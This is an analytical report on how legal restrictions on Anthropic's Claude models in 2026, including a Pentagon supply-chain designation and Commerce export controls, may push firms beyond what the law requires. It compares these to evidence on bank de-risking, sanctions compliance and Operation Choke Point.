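The most formal route is a flow-down clause in federal contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (52.204-30, 2023). It enforces orders issued under the 2018 supply chain law. Once an order names a supplier, a contractor may not provide or use that supplier's products "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause goes into every subcontract down the chain, even those for commercial software. According to the National Law Review, small purchases and small businesses are not exempt.

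Suppose the Air Force buys a radar from a contractor. The contractor hires an engineering firm, which uses a drafting tool from a software company that has never dealt with the military. If the tool runs on a banned model, the clause covers the tool when the engineers use it on the radar, but not when only the firm's accountants use it.

The main contractor must check a government database, SAM.gov, for new orders at least every three months. When it finds one, it must search the information it already holds for any use of the named products, but it need not carry out an audit. It must report any use within three business days, and within another ten it must explain what it had done to prevent that use. A new order bars a product from an existing contract only after the government adds the order to that contract, but the duty to report starts earlier. A contractor could therefore have to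 tell the Pentagon that it is using a product it is still allowed to use, which some managers would presumably rather avoid.

Subcontractors have no duty to check the database. They may first hear of an order from a customer, who may describe it more broadly than it is written.

Firms bidding for a contract must run the same search under a companion provision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which also covers what they must declare. A false declaration to the government can be very expensive, so a careful bidder will want signed statements from its suppliers. "We do not use Claude" is easier to sign and check than "we do not use Claude on the work we do for you", so a supplier may give up Claude altogether to sign the simpler statement.

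Lawyers disagreed about whether any of this applied to Anthropic. The Pentagon invoked the 2018 law in its letter, but the law firm Wiley wrote in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had not issued an exclusion order under it. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* seems to treat the designation as the second such order, after the one against Acronis. JD Supra's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* told contractors that they faced no contract clause or deadline. On Wiley's account, contractors did not yet have an order to pass down to their suppliers, though they could still question suppliers without one.

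### What runs underneath the product?

Kilpatrick suggested that a contractor first check whether its contracts contain the clause, and then whether it uses Anthropic's products to perform them. A customer can skip both steps and ask in a questionnaire whether a supplier uses Anthropic's products at all. It can also send the questionnaire to suppliers on work unrelated to defence.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (16 March 2026) reported that legal technology companies faced such questions within weeks. These companies sell software for tasks such as reviewing contracts and managing cases, and most build it on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their customers include law firms and government agencies, which may not know which model handles their documents. Anthropic said the designation left the vast majority of its customers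 unaffected. The law firm Mayer Brown nevertheless warned contractors to expect "directives and inquiries" from customers on their other government contracts too, and advised them to work out whether they could do the same work without Anthropic.

The vendors reacted in different ways:

- Filevine, which makes software for running a legal practice, began a high-priority review and talked to its government clients, including the military.
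- August, a start-up serving law firms, had already heard from clients who were working out what the designation meant for their own compliance. Its chief executive said that its software could change models without disruption, but objected to pushing the industry "toward inferior tools over a contract disagreement".
- The chief executive of Spellbook, which makes contract software, called Claude Opus 4.6 probably the best model for legal work and expected a switch to be disruptive.
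- A senior managing director at the consultancy FTI Technology said that if a client was "spooked", FTI would switch to an OpenAI model.

None of the four said it had dropped Claude for everyone. FTI's answer is the most informative because it tied the choice of model to how nervous the client was rather than to what the law required. It also shows why such retreats are hard to count. A vendor that moves one client's work to OpenAI is still an Anthropic customer, though a smaller one, and neither company has to announce the change.

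Such chains involve many firms. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations that develop, supply or use AI. They treat a model developer as upstream of every organisation its products eventually reach, including those it has never dealt with. Their map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big developers, so it may well miss a supermarket's dependence on a scheduling tool that uses Claude.

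### An example with three tiers

Questions from a few defence contractors could affect thousands of firms that have no defence business, as a small calculation shows. Suppose ten contractors each ask ten direct suppliers for assurance about Claude. Each of those 100 suppliers then asks two software makers whose products run on Claude, so the question reaches 200 software makers. Suppose also that at both levels a share s of firms drop Claude instead of documenting how they use it, and that every firm passes the question on whether or not it drops Claude.

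Each software maker also serves k customers with no federal business. If it removes Claude from its product, all of them lose it. Assuming that no customer buys from two of these makers, the number of firms affected far from defence is

200 × s × k.

| Share of suppliers that drop Claude | 20 other customers each | 100 other customers each | 500 other customers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
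| 10% | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 1,200 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

If the share is 10 percent and each software maker has 100 customers, ten direct suppliers and 20 software makers decide to drop Claude. Another 2,000 firms lose it without deciding to. Doubling either the share or the number of customers per software maker doubles the 2,000.

The result also depends on whether suppliers can reuse their paperwork. Suppose the direct suppliers all buy from the same 40 software makers, so that each maker gets the question five times. If each request carries a separate 10 percent chance that the maker drops Claude, 41 percent of the makers, or about 16, will drop it. If a maker can write one explanation and send it to everyone, only the first request carries that risk, and about four will drop it. If each maker has 100 other customers, roughly 1,600 firms are affected in the first case and 400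 in the second. A standard form that customers agreed to accept could therefore prevent much of the spread without any change in the law.

The legal technology vendors' example suggests another correction to the table. A software maker that can run several models may do as FTI proposed and switch models only for the client who asks. If four in five of the makers that retreat do this, the number of affected firms falls from 2,000 to 400.

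Nobody has measured what share of Anthropic's customers would give up Claude easily, but the difficulty of switching models gives some idea of which ones would. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey in which 47 percent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Of those, 70 percent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. For most of these companies, a few days of paperwork would have been less work than replacing the model. The firms most likely to drop Claude over a questionnaire are those that barely depend on it or have already set up an alternative.

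### Lawyers, lenders and insurers

Law firms spread news of the restriction faster than contracts could. Trump and Hegseth published their posts on a Friday, and by Monday, 2 March, a day before the formal determination, at least two large firms had written to clients. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, noted that neither post cited legal authority. Mayer Brown (2026), in *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, attributed Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" to Trump, but explained that orders under the 2018 law should cover only a contractor's federal work. On 10 March, after the Pentagon's letters had arrived, Mayer Brown (2026) told clients that the designation applied only to the Department's own purchasing.

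The alerts were mostly reassuring about the law, but following their practical advice brings a firm closer to dropping Claude, since mapping every use of it and preparing an alternative is much of the work of leaving. The advice also reached companies that sell nothing to the military. Hengesbaugh wrote *To Claude or not to Claude, that is the question* for an association of privacy professionals before anyone outside the dispute had seen the order. He thought the order was narrow if Anthropic had described it correctly, but said further orders were possible. This was sensible advice, and it gave even companies with no defence work a reason to think about the next restriction. Lawyers have some incentive to err toward caution, because a client is more likely to blame them for a missed risk than for a wasted precaution.

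Lenders and insurers could spread caution even further, because nearly every firm deals with them. A bank that lends to a software company may want to know whether the company could survive the loss of its main model. An insurer has to worry about many clients suffering the same loss at once. But Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that AI losses can spread even among clients that use different providers. An insurer that accepts this has little reason to reward a client merely for replacing Anthropic with a competitor. There is little public evidence that insurers or lenders put pressure on Claude's users in 2026, so this channel is mostly hypothetical.

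### When firms copy one another

Firms may also retreat because other firms have. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that this can happen even when everyone is rational and nobody gains from conforming. They called this an informational cascade, which arises when people decide one after another and can see others' choices but not the information behind them.

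Suppose Claude is safe to use for firms with no defence work, but the firms initially give this a 50 percent chance of being true. Each asks its own lawyers, who are right 60 percent of the time.

1. The first firm follows its lawyers, so there is a 40 percent chance that it drops Claude.
2. If the second firm's lawyers also advise dropping Claude, it does. If they advise keeping it, their opinion and the first firm's decision cancel out, and it tosses a coin.
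3. If both firms have dropped Claude, the third drops it too, whatever its own lawyers advise, because two decisions to leave outweigh one opinion in favour of staying.
4. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have left in any case. It is in the same position and does the same, as does every firm after it.

The chance that the first two firms both drop Claude is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 28 percent. The chance that both keep it is 48 percent. Otherwise they split, their decisions cancel out, and the next firm starts over. The probability that the whole industry eventually abandons a safe product is therefore 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 percent. That is only slightly better than the 40 percent error rate of a single firm's lawyers. A hundred firms that pooled their legal opinions and followed the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

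Cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows that the crowd may be following only two opinions, so a modest piece of public information, such as a court ruling, can reverse the cascade.

The cascade model requires firms to see each other's decisions. This may not hold for Anthropic's customers, because companies seldom announce that they have changed the AI model inside a product. Other firms are more likely to hear about the change through shared lawyers, suppliers or the trade press. If ten companies pause after reading the same alert, they are reacting to common advice rather than to each other, so this is not a cascade, though an outsider would find it hard to tell the difference. The legal technology vendors were watching their clients more than their competitors. Imitation may have added to the caution of 2026, but there is better evidence that requests from customers did.

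### The June export controls

In June a different kind of restriction cut off far more users in one evening. Most of them had made no decision about Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

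Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under US export rules, letting a foreigner inside the United States have a controlled technology can count as exporting it, so the licence requirement extended to a French engineer in Chicago and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

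The directive did not cover American citizens, but they lost access to both models too. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling them for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

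The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the restriction. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable and that he had declined. The article also quoted a UK government tester whose team had obtained malicious answers from the model within hours. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the Amazon method exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge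 of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that no other department had to approve such a letter (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic has published more of its evidence than the government has, but it was testing its own product.

### Why a narrow rule stopped everyone

Anthropic's shutdown was over-compliance, but it had a different cause from the caution that spread in March. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic understood the rule but could not apply it to foreigners alone, because it had no way of telling them apart from other users. Clearer guidance would not have helped the company, though it might have reassured a nervous contractor.

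A system for blocking foreign users would have to reach beyond Anthropic's login page. A company may build Fable into a program that hundreds of employees use, and Anthropic sees only the program's requests, not the person behind each one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that foreign employees might be using the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Forrester's *Total Recall* reached a similar conclusion. If Anthropic had been able to block foreigners, and to show that its customers could too, it would not have needed to shut everyone out. But doing so would have meant collecting citizenship details from customers and their staff, which raises privacy problems.

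Separating users was easier on a small scale. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). That took two weeks and required the government's approval, so it does not show that Anthropic could have done the same for Fable's users overnight.

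The effect also spread in an unusual direction, from supplier to customer. In March, nervous customers had questioned their suppliers, and each firm could decide how to answer. In June, the supplier switched off the product, so an American company that used a tool built on Fable lost it even if its lawyers had no concerns.

### How the models came back

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Cyber Security News (2026), his letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

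Anthropic says it also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and early access for officials to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a general release. It had trained a new classifier with the government, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it said that this blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stopped more harmless programming requests than before and sent them to an older model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days of getting Fable back that it had become worse. None of this affected the Pentagon's designation, which came from a different department and a separate dispute.

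### Backup models

The shutdown probably did little immediate damage to businesses because, as Forrester pointed out, Fable was only three days old and most companies had not yet built anything important on it. Forrester advised companies to keep tested substitutes ready and to ask suppliers which models their products contain and whether they have substitutes of their own. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* called reliance on a single model "a fatal liability" and told technology chiefs to pay for minimum backup options at once. Advice like this creates another round of questionnaires, this time among companies with no connection to defence, though asking a supplier for a backup is a much smaller demand than asking it to remove Claude.

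Some companies seem to have listened. A security executive told IT Brew in July that many people were now "planning better than what they ever did" (*Should companies plan to switch AI models?*). The insurer Liberty Mutual reportedly kept working through the shutdown because it could switch between models and had one of its own, LibertyGPT. This account is second-hand (葉, 2026, *Anthropic AI服務暫停近三週 利寶互助保險仰賴內部資源維持運作*), and it is unclear how much the insurer could have come to depend on Fable in three days. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers, spoke of "huge" interest from new customers (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*), but it had every reason to say so, and enquiries don't always become contracts.

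A second supplier offers less protection if the government may restrict that one too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Forrester thought that switching to a European or Chinese developer would only exchange one government's control for another's, although it saw some use for foreign models as backups. The substitute also has to work. In the October survey that Marshall describes, 45 percent of the respondents whose companies had replaced a model said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model, an option they would not have during a shutdown.

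## What does the record of banks show about withdrawal beyond the law?

For more than a decade, economists have studied how banks drop lawful customers, mostly in correspondent banking. A small bank in Bosnia, for example, may have no way to pay a supplier's bank in New York directly, so it keeps an account with a large international bank that can. The large bank then has to worry about whose money it is moving.

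### How a bank comes to drop a lawful customer

Suppose the large bank earns $5 on each payment and the Bosnian bank sends 20,000 payments a year, for a total of $100,000. Checking the Bosnian bank's owners, customers and controls costs $60,000 a year however many payments it sends, so the large bank makes $40,000. Then regulators begin to expect deeper checks, the cost doubles to $120,000, and the account loses $20,000 a year. A Turkish bank that sends ten times as many payments still earns the large bank $880,000 after the cost of the same checks. The large bank keeps the Turkish account and closes the Bosnian one, although neither client bank has done anything wrong.

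The risk of a fine makes small accounts even less attractive. In June 2014 US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation, and that the largest earlier fine for financial crime was $1.9 billion, against HSBC. If a bank thinks an account has a one in 100,000 chance each year of leading to a fine as large as BNP Paribas's, its expected loss is $89,000 a year. That is more than twice what the Bosnian account earned before the checks became more expensive.

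*Global Payment Disruptions and Firm-Level Exports* (De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz, 2022) reports that BNP Paribas had removed information from transfers worth more than $190 billion to hide where the money was going. Banks that had done nothing of the kind also had some reason to worry, because the US Justice Department announced in 2014 that American courts could try any transaction, anywhere, that threatened the integrity of the US financial system. Many people in banking expected harsher enforcement to follow. The same year, Standard Chartered told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*.

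Regulators said they had not asked banks to withdraw further than the law required. *Who's driving the ship?* (Nance and Tsingou, 2020) quotes Thomas Curry, then head of the main US bank regulator, telling compliance staff in March 2014 that riskier customers called for stronger controls, "not a strategy of total avoidance". A British regulator, Tracey McDermott, said her agency's rules did not require banks to treat a whole sector alike. These statements are some of the best evidence that banks went further than the rules demanded, but officials who were imposing record fines also had a reason to blame the banks for the side effects.

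### How many relationships ended, and why?

*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) uses records from SWIFT, the network that carries most payment messages between banks, to count the banks exchanging messages between each pair of countries. Between 2011 and 2018 the worldwide count fell by 20 percent, with regional declines ranging from 12 percent in Northern America to 30 percent in Latin America. The number of country pairs with any payments between them fell from about 10,800 to 9,800. WOCCU, an association of credit unions, puts the loss of correspondent relationships at about 25 percent by 2020.

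Yet the value of payments rose over the same years, and few countries lost access completely. This doesn't prove that customers were unharmed. Rice and von Peter could not tell whether people were sending more money abroad or whether each payment was passing through more banks, which would add messages to the data without adding trade.

Rice and von Peter also compared the countries that lost many correspondents with those that lost few. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls. Countries it had repeatedly listed lost about 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. Corrupt countries also lost more, while economic growth and trade helped countries keep theirs. But the number of years a country had spent under US sanctions made no clear difference, and Congo and South Sudan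 even gained correspondents. If fear of sanctions had driven the retreat, sanctioned countries should have been among the hardest hit. The analysis is only a rough test, as Rice and von Peter acknowledge, because it relies on national averages and leaves out many countries for lack of data.

A bank that leaves a country with weak controls may be doing what the rules intend. Nance and Tsingou therefore object to treating every closed relationship as de-risking. They reserve the term for cases when the bank would have served the customers if it had not feared regulators. A count of closed accounts can't show what the bank would otherwise have done.

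Nance and Tsingou also argue that the alarm over de-risking came before the evidence. The earliest use of the term in this sense that they found was in a US regulator's report from 2013. By the end of 2014 the FATF, the British regulator and Mexico's government had all taken up the subject. The World Bank published the first direct data only in 2015, from a survey it described as a way to check "stories and anecdotes". Nance and Tsingou suspect that banks that disliked anti-money-laundering rules had found an effective way to complain about them. Their paper is a conference draft with an unfinished analysis of fines. They accept that de-risking may do serious harm, but object that regulators were discussing remedies before anyone had established the cause.

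Surveys have not settled the cause either, because the answer depends on whom the researchers ask:

- In the World Bank's survey, 95 percent of large banks said that concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing had led them to end relationships, and 80 percent mentioned low profits. Among banking authorities only 48 percent mentioned those concerns, and the most common answer was low profits.
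- In a later survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40 percent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason, and about 22 percent of correspondents had ended relationships over compliance or reputation.
- Borchert and colleagues asked 91 banks in 28 countries that relied on correspondents. As the main reason for the decline, 37 percent said that there was too little business to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement. Only 3 percent thought that weaker demand from their own customers was important. These banks were on the receiving end, so they were partly guessing at other banks' motives.

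The question may also be badly posed. In the Bosnian example, the large bank could truthfully say that it closed the account because the account lost money, or that it did so because of regulation, since the account was profitable until the checks became more expensive. A survey that makes the bank choose one answer will record either an ordinary business decision or an effect of regulation, depending on how the manager reads the form.

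Costs explain where banks withdrew at least as well as fear does. Nance and Tsingou report that the Americas outside North America lost 30.5 percent of their correspondents between 2012 and 2018, with especially heavy losses in the Caribbean. Small islands send few payments, so a fixed cost of checking is higher per payment. An early survey of Arab banks found no systematic withdrawal except from countries under sanctions, though banks worried mainly about terrorist financing would presumably have left the Middle East first. The exception for countries under sanctions is hard to reconcile with Rice and von Peter's result, and neither source explains the difference.

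### What happened to exporters?

Borchert and colleagues studied what happened to companies when a local bank lost its correspondent bank. They asked 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when they had lost correspondents, and located the banks' branches. For each exporter in a town where at least one branch had lost a correspondent, they found a similar exporter, in the same country and industry, in a town where none had. The matched sample had 23,751 firms, with data from 2011 to 2020.

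In the year of the loss, firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the firms they were matched with. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export sales were 53 percent lower after two years, counting firms that had stopped exporting. Employment was 3.3 percent lower within a year and 11.8 percent lower after four. The rules on financial crime did not forbid an ordinary furniture maker to sell abroad, so most of this damage presumably fell on firms the rules were not meant to stop.

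The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. A 35-point drop is very large given that, on average, only about 60 percent of the branches in an affected town had lost a correspondent, so many firms there used a bank that had kept its own. A second statistical method gave similar results, but it also showed small differences between the two groups of firms before any correspondent had left, which weakens the assumption that they would otherwise have developed alike. Another finding changed between drafts. In 2022 De Haas and colleagues reported that the affected firms did not make up for lost exports with sales at home, but a year later Borchert and colleagues revised the analysis and found that they partly did.

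The losses also spread to firms whose local banks had kept all their correspondents. Exporters in unaffected towns became slightly less likely to export when more of their industry elsewhere in the country had been affected. Borchert and colleagues suggest that some foreign buyers who lost one supplier moved all their orders to another country. But unaffected firms in those industries exported slightly more on average, so some probably picked up business their competitors had lost.

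A second test compared trade growth in 17 countries in the 12 months before and after the BNP Paribas fine. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in countries that lost many correspondents than in countries that lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. This test can't isolate the effect of the fine, because it counts correspondents lost from 2011 to 2016, not just those lost after the fine.

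These losses are compatible with the rise in worldwide payments, since a few thousand small exporters have little effect on global totals. Substitutes were hard to find because many correspondents left at about the same time and few banks offer the service. Five banks account for 92 percent of American trade finance claims. For banks that kept their access, the cost of these services rose by an average of 35 percent between 2017 and 2019.

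### Do banks respond to the law or to its enforcement?

Sanctions make a better test than rules on money laundering because they begin on a known date and apply in some countries but not others. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) used confidential data from Germany's central bank on how much German banks lent in each foreign country from 2002 to 2015. The data also covered the banks' branches and subsidiaries abroad, so the study could compare parts of the same banking group under different governments.

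Banks in Germany cut their lending in countries under sanctions by about 37 percent, while their foreign affiliates often increased theirs. Some of those affiliates were in countries that had not adopted the sanctions, but even in countries that had, affiliates lent more if the local institutions and policies against crime were weak. The Conversation's *Financial sanctions* reports that affiliates outside the FATF's membership raised their lending by an average of 95 percent relative to German banks inside it. For affiliates in countries on the FATF's blacklist, the increase was 151 percent.

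This is strong evidence that expected enforcement matters as well as the text of the law. If a cautious head office had been the cause, its affiliates in Germany and abroad should have cut lending together. The 37 percent figure is weaker evidence of over-compliance. Some of the lost lending was probably lawful, because it went to borrowers the sanctions did not name, but the data do not show how much. The results for affiliates also differ somewhat between versions of the study. In the working paper, *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (2018), the average affiliate abroad had not changed its lending.

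Companies outside banking seem to have coped better. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2021) found in *Cheap talk?* that German firms affected by financial sanctions did more business with other countries, including some with close trade ties to the country under sanctions. Their employment and total sales did not suffer. These firms were unusually large and often had other customers, unlike the small exporters in Bosnia or Turkey.

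If caution spreads beyond the law, American penalties should reduce trade between other countries. Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, tested this with trade data from 2003 to 2015. They found that when the United States penalised violators more often and more severely, trade between its sanctions targets and third countries declined significantly. This held even when the penalised company came from neither of the two trading countries. For instance, trade between Turkey and Iran could fall after a fine on a French bank.

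This is a correlation, and the United States may punish violators hardest in the same years that it tightens sanctions. Some of the lost trade was also probably illegal under American law, since a sale between two foreign companies can fall under US sanctions if they settle it in dollars through a New York bank. But Early and Peterson's result is hard to explain if firms look only at the rules that bind them, because a penalty on another firm does not change those rules.

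### Before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Research on Russia shows that firms can do too much and too little about the same sanctions. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2022), in *The impact of sanctions on cross-border transactions*, examined about 560,000 payments with a Russian connection made between July 2021 and November 2022. The share of payments going to Russian banks sanctioned after the invasion fell by more than 85 percent between early February and late March 2022. From April to October, these banks still received between 0.01 and 0.15 percent of the value in the data, which Bandyopadhyay and Heywood attribute to gaps in other banks' controls.

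Money flowing out of Russia recovered much further. It fell by 95 percent from February to April but was back to 66 percent of its February level by October. This recovery may have complied with the sanctions, because American and European governments had exempted energy payments. At the peaks in May and July, one exempt bank in the oil and gas business received over 90 percent of the value that sanctioned banks sent.

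Payments into all Russian banks, including those under no sanctions, fell by 83 percent between February and March. This fall overstates how far banks withdrew from lawful business, because the total includes sanctioned banks, and trade bans and the war would have reduced payments even if banks had done no more than the law required. The sample also leans towards cautious banks, because the payments came from those worried enough about sanctions to hire a firm to check their records.

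For an experiment in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) sent more than 10,000 emails to law firms, accountants and company-formation services worldwide, asking for help setting up a shell company or opening a corporate bank account. Some emails used the names of six Russian officials under Magnitsky sanctions, which punish people involved in corruption or human rights abuses, with only the middle initial changed. The others supposedly came from people with ordinary names in Australia, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. The researchers did not write to banks because deceiving a bank in this way is a crime.

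The first round ran from November 2019 to December 2020, and the second took place in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The sanctions laws did not change in between. Firms in countries without a Magnitsky law had to check a customer's identity but did not have to turn these officials away.

| Where and when | No reply to sanctioned names | No reply to ordinary names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
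| Magnitsky law, 2019–2020 | 77.5% | 75.6% | 2 points |
| Magnitsky law, May 2022 | 84.5% | 68.1% | 16 points |
| No such law, 2019–2020 | 64.0% | 62.8% | 1 point |
| No such law, May 2022 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 14 points |

Before the invasion, firms that were legally required to reject the officials treated them almost the same as anyone else. Afterwards, firms in countries without that requirement ignored the officials almost as often as firms in countries with it. Findley and colleagues conclude that the war changed behaviour more than the law did, though they stress that the effects were generally stronger where there was a law.

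For countries without a Magnitsky law, this is close to direct evidence that firms withdrew when the law did not require it. The cause is less certain because the ordinary names were all Western, so the experiment can't distinguish fear of sanctions from reluctance to deal with any Russian in May 2022. Emails from Russians who were not on any list would have separated the two.

Many firms also remained careless. After the invasion, about one in five replies to sanctioned names in countries with a Magnitsky law still offered a company or an account without requiring proper proof of identity. The more careful firms mostly protected themselves by not answering. Few wrote back to refuse, so a count of stated refusals would have missed most of the withdrawal.

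### Operation Choke Point

The closest parallel to the restrictions on Anthropic is Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013 and involved no sanctions or foreign country. The US Justice Department pressed banks over customers that officials considered risky, even though the customers' businesses were legal and no statute required the banks to drop them. These customers included payday lenders, gun and ammunition dealers, tobacco sellers and online gambling sites.

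The method depended on the banks' fear of their regulators. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal memo from November 2012 that described banks as sensitive to the risk of legal liability and regulatory action. Between February and August 2013, the Justice Department issued 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. The list of "high-risk" businesses came from a 2011 article that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had meant as informal guidance. Bank executives later told the FDIC's inspector general that such references had created the impression that the agency discouraged banks from serving these customers.

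People still disagree about what the operation was for. The Intercept's *More Trump Populism* (2017) defends it as a way to stop banks from earning fees by helping fraudsters take people's money. In one case, Four Oaks Bank earned $800,000 in fees from a payment processor. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* accepts that the operation began with fraud but says that officials quickly turned it against lawful businesses they disliked. Overlawyered's *Operation Choke Point*, a post on a blog critical of the operation, describes FDIC documents that show officials pressing banks to end relationships with payday lenders and discussing how the banks should present those decisions. The inspector general found no evidence that the FDIC had used its list to choose which banks to target. The Justice Department ended the operation in August 2017 after years of criticism in Congress.

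The operation reached only some banks, and at different times, so Sachdeva and colleagues could compare them. They used confidential Federal Reserve data from 2012 to 2016 on loans of more than $1 million by banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Their sample had 5,670 firms in the affected industries. Before the operation, the banks that later came under pressure had looked much like the others, including in how much they lent to those industries.

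Once a bank came under pressure, it cut the credit it offered to firms in these industries with less than $250 million in assets by 9.5 percent, relative to banks that were not under pressure. Larger firms saw no significant cut. Banks under pressure also became almost twice as likely to end a relationship in a given quarter, as the rate rose by 4.5 percentage points from a normal 4.8 percent.

The firms mostly found other lenders. They opened new relationships with banks outside the operation at a rate 74 percent above normal and became less likely to lose the ones they already had. Their total credit, debt, profits and investment did not change significantly. Smaller firms got somewhat worse terms, with shorter loans and more demands for collateral, and those already heavily in debt lost some credit overall. Large profitable firms increased their credit, perhaps to protect themselves against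 later cuts. Billy Xu, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed* that other banks stepped in because officials had singled out only some of them.

The result is reassuring for firms that need only one willing lender and can choose among many, but the study leaves out the firms most likely to have suffered. It excludes payday lenders, the operation's main targets, because few of them borrowed from banks of this size. It also excludes loans under $1 million, so a corner gun shop would not appear in it. It measures loans rather than payment services, which a shop may find harder to replace. The official list of targeted banks is still secret, so the researchers reconstructed it largely from an expert's report in payday lenders' lawsuit against the FDIC. Errors in the reconstructed list would probably make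 the measured effects too small.

Choke Point resembles Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, because in both cases a firm could be right about the law and still fear the officials it depended on. But Choke Point pushed banks to drop certain customers, while the restrictions on Anthropic pushed customers to drop a supplier. A gun dealer that lost its bank needed only one new bank, whereas a vendor has to replace the revenue from every customer it loses. Part of the pressure on Anthropic also rests on a designation that the D.C. Circuit has upheld, which gives contractors a legal reason for some of their caution. The banks had no such reason.

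### How much of the withdrawal exceeded the law?

Researchers have measured banks' withdrawal and some of the resulting harm fairly well. Calling the withdrawal over-compliance requires an assumption about what the law allowed or why the bank left, and that assumption differs from study to study.

| Evidence | Measured | Assumption needed to call it over-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent relationships, 2011–2018 | A 20% fall worldwide | Banks would have kept many of these accounts if they had not feared regulators |
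| Exporters in four countries | Lower exports and employment after local banks lost correspondents | The correspondents had no legal duty to leave |
| German banks | About 37% less lending from Germany to countries under sanctions | A good part of the lost lending was lawful |
| Third-country trade, 2003–2015 | Less trade with sanctions targets when US enforcement was heavier | The lost trade was outside US law and had no other cause |
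| Payments to Russian banks, 2022 | An 83% fall in a month | War and trade bans do not explain the fall |
| Emails in countries without a Magnitsky law | A gap of 14 points in replies after the invasion | Firms feared the sanctions, not Russians in general |
| Operation Choke Point | 9.5% less credit for smaller firms from banks under pressure | The banks had not agreed with regulators to withdraw |

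The assumptions are easiest to accept for the emails and for Choke Point, because no law required the firms to turn these customers away. Some doubt remains even there, because some banks had agreements with the FDIC that restricted services to gun dealers, according to the expert's report that Sachdeva and colleagues quote. A bank that dropped a gun shop under such an agreement was keeping a promise to its regulator, although no statute required it to make that promise.

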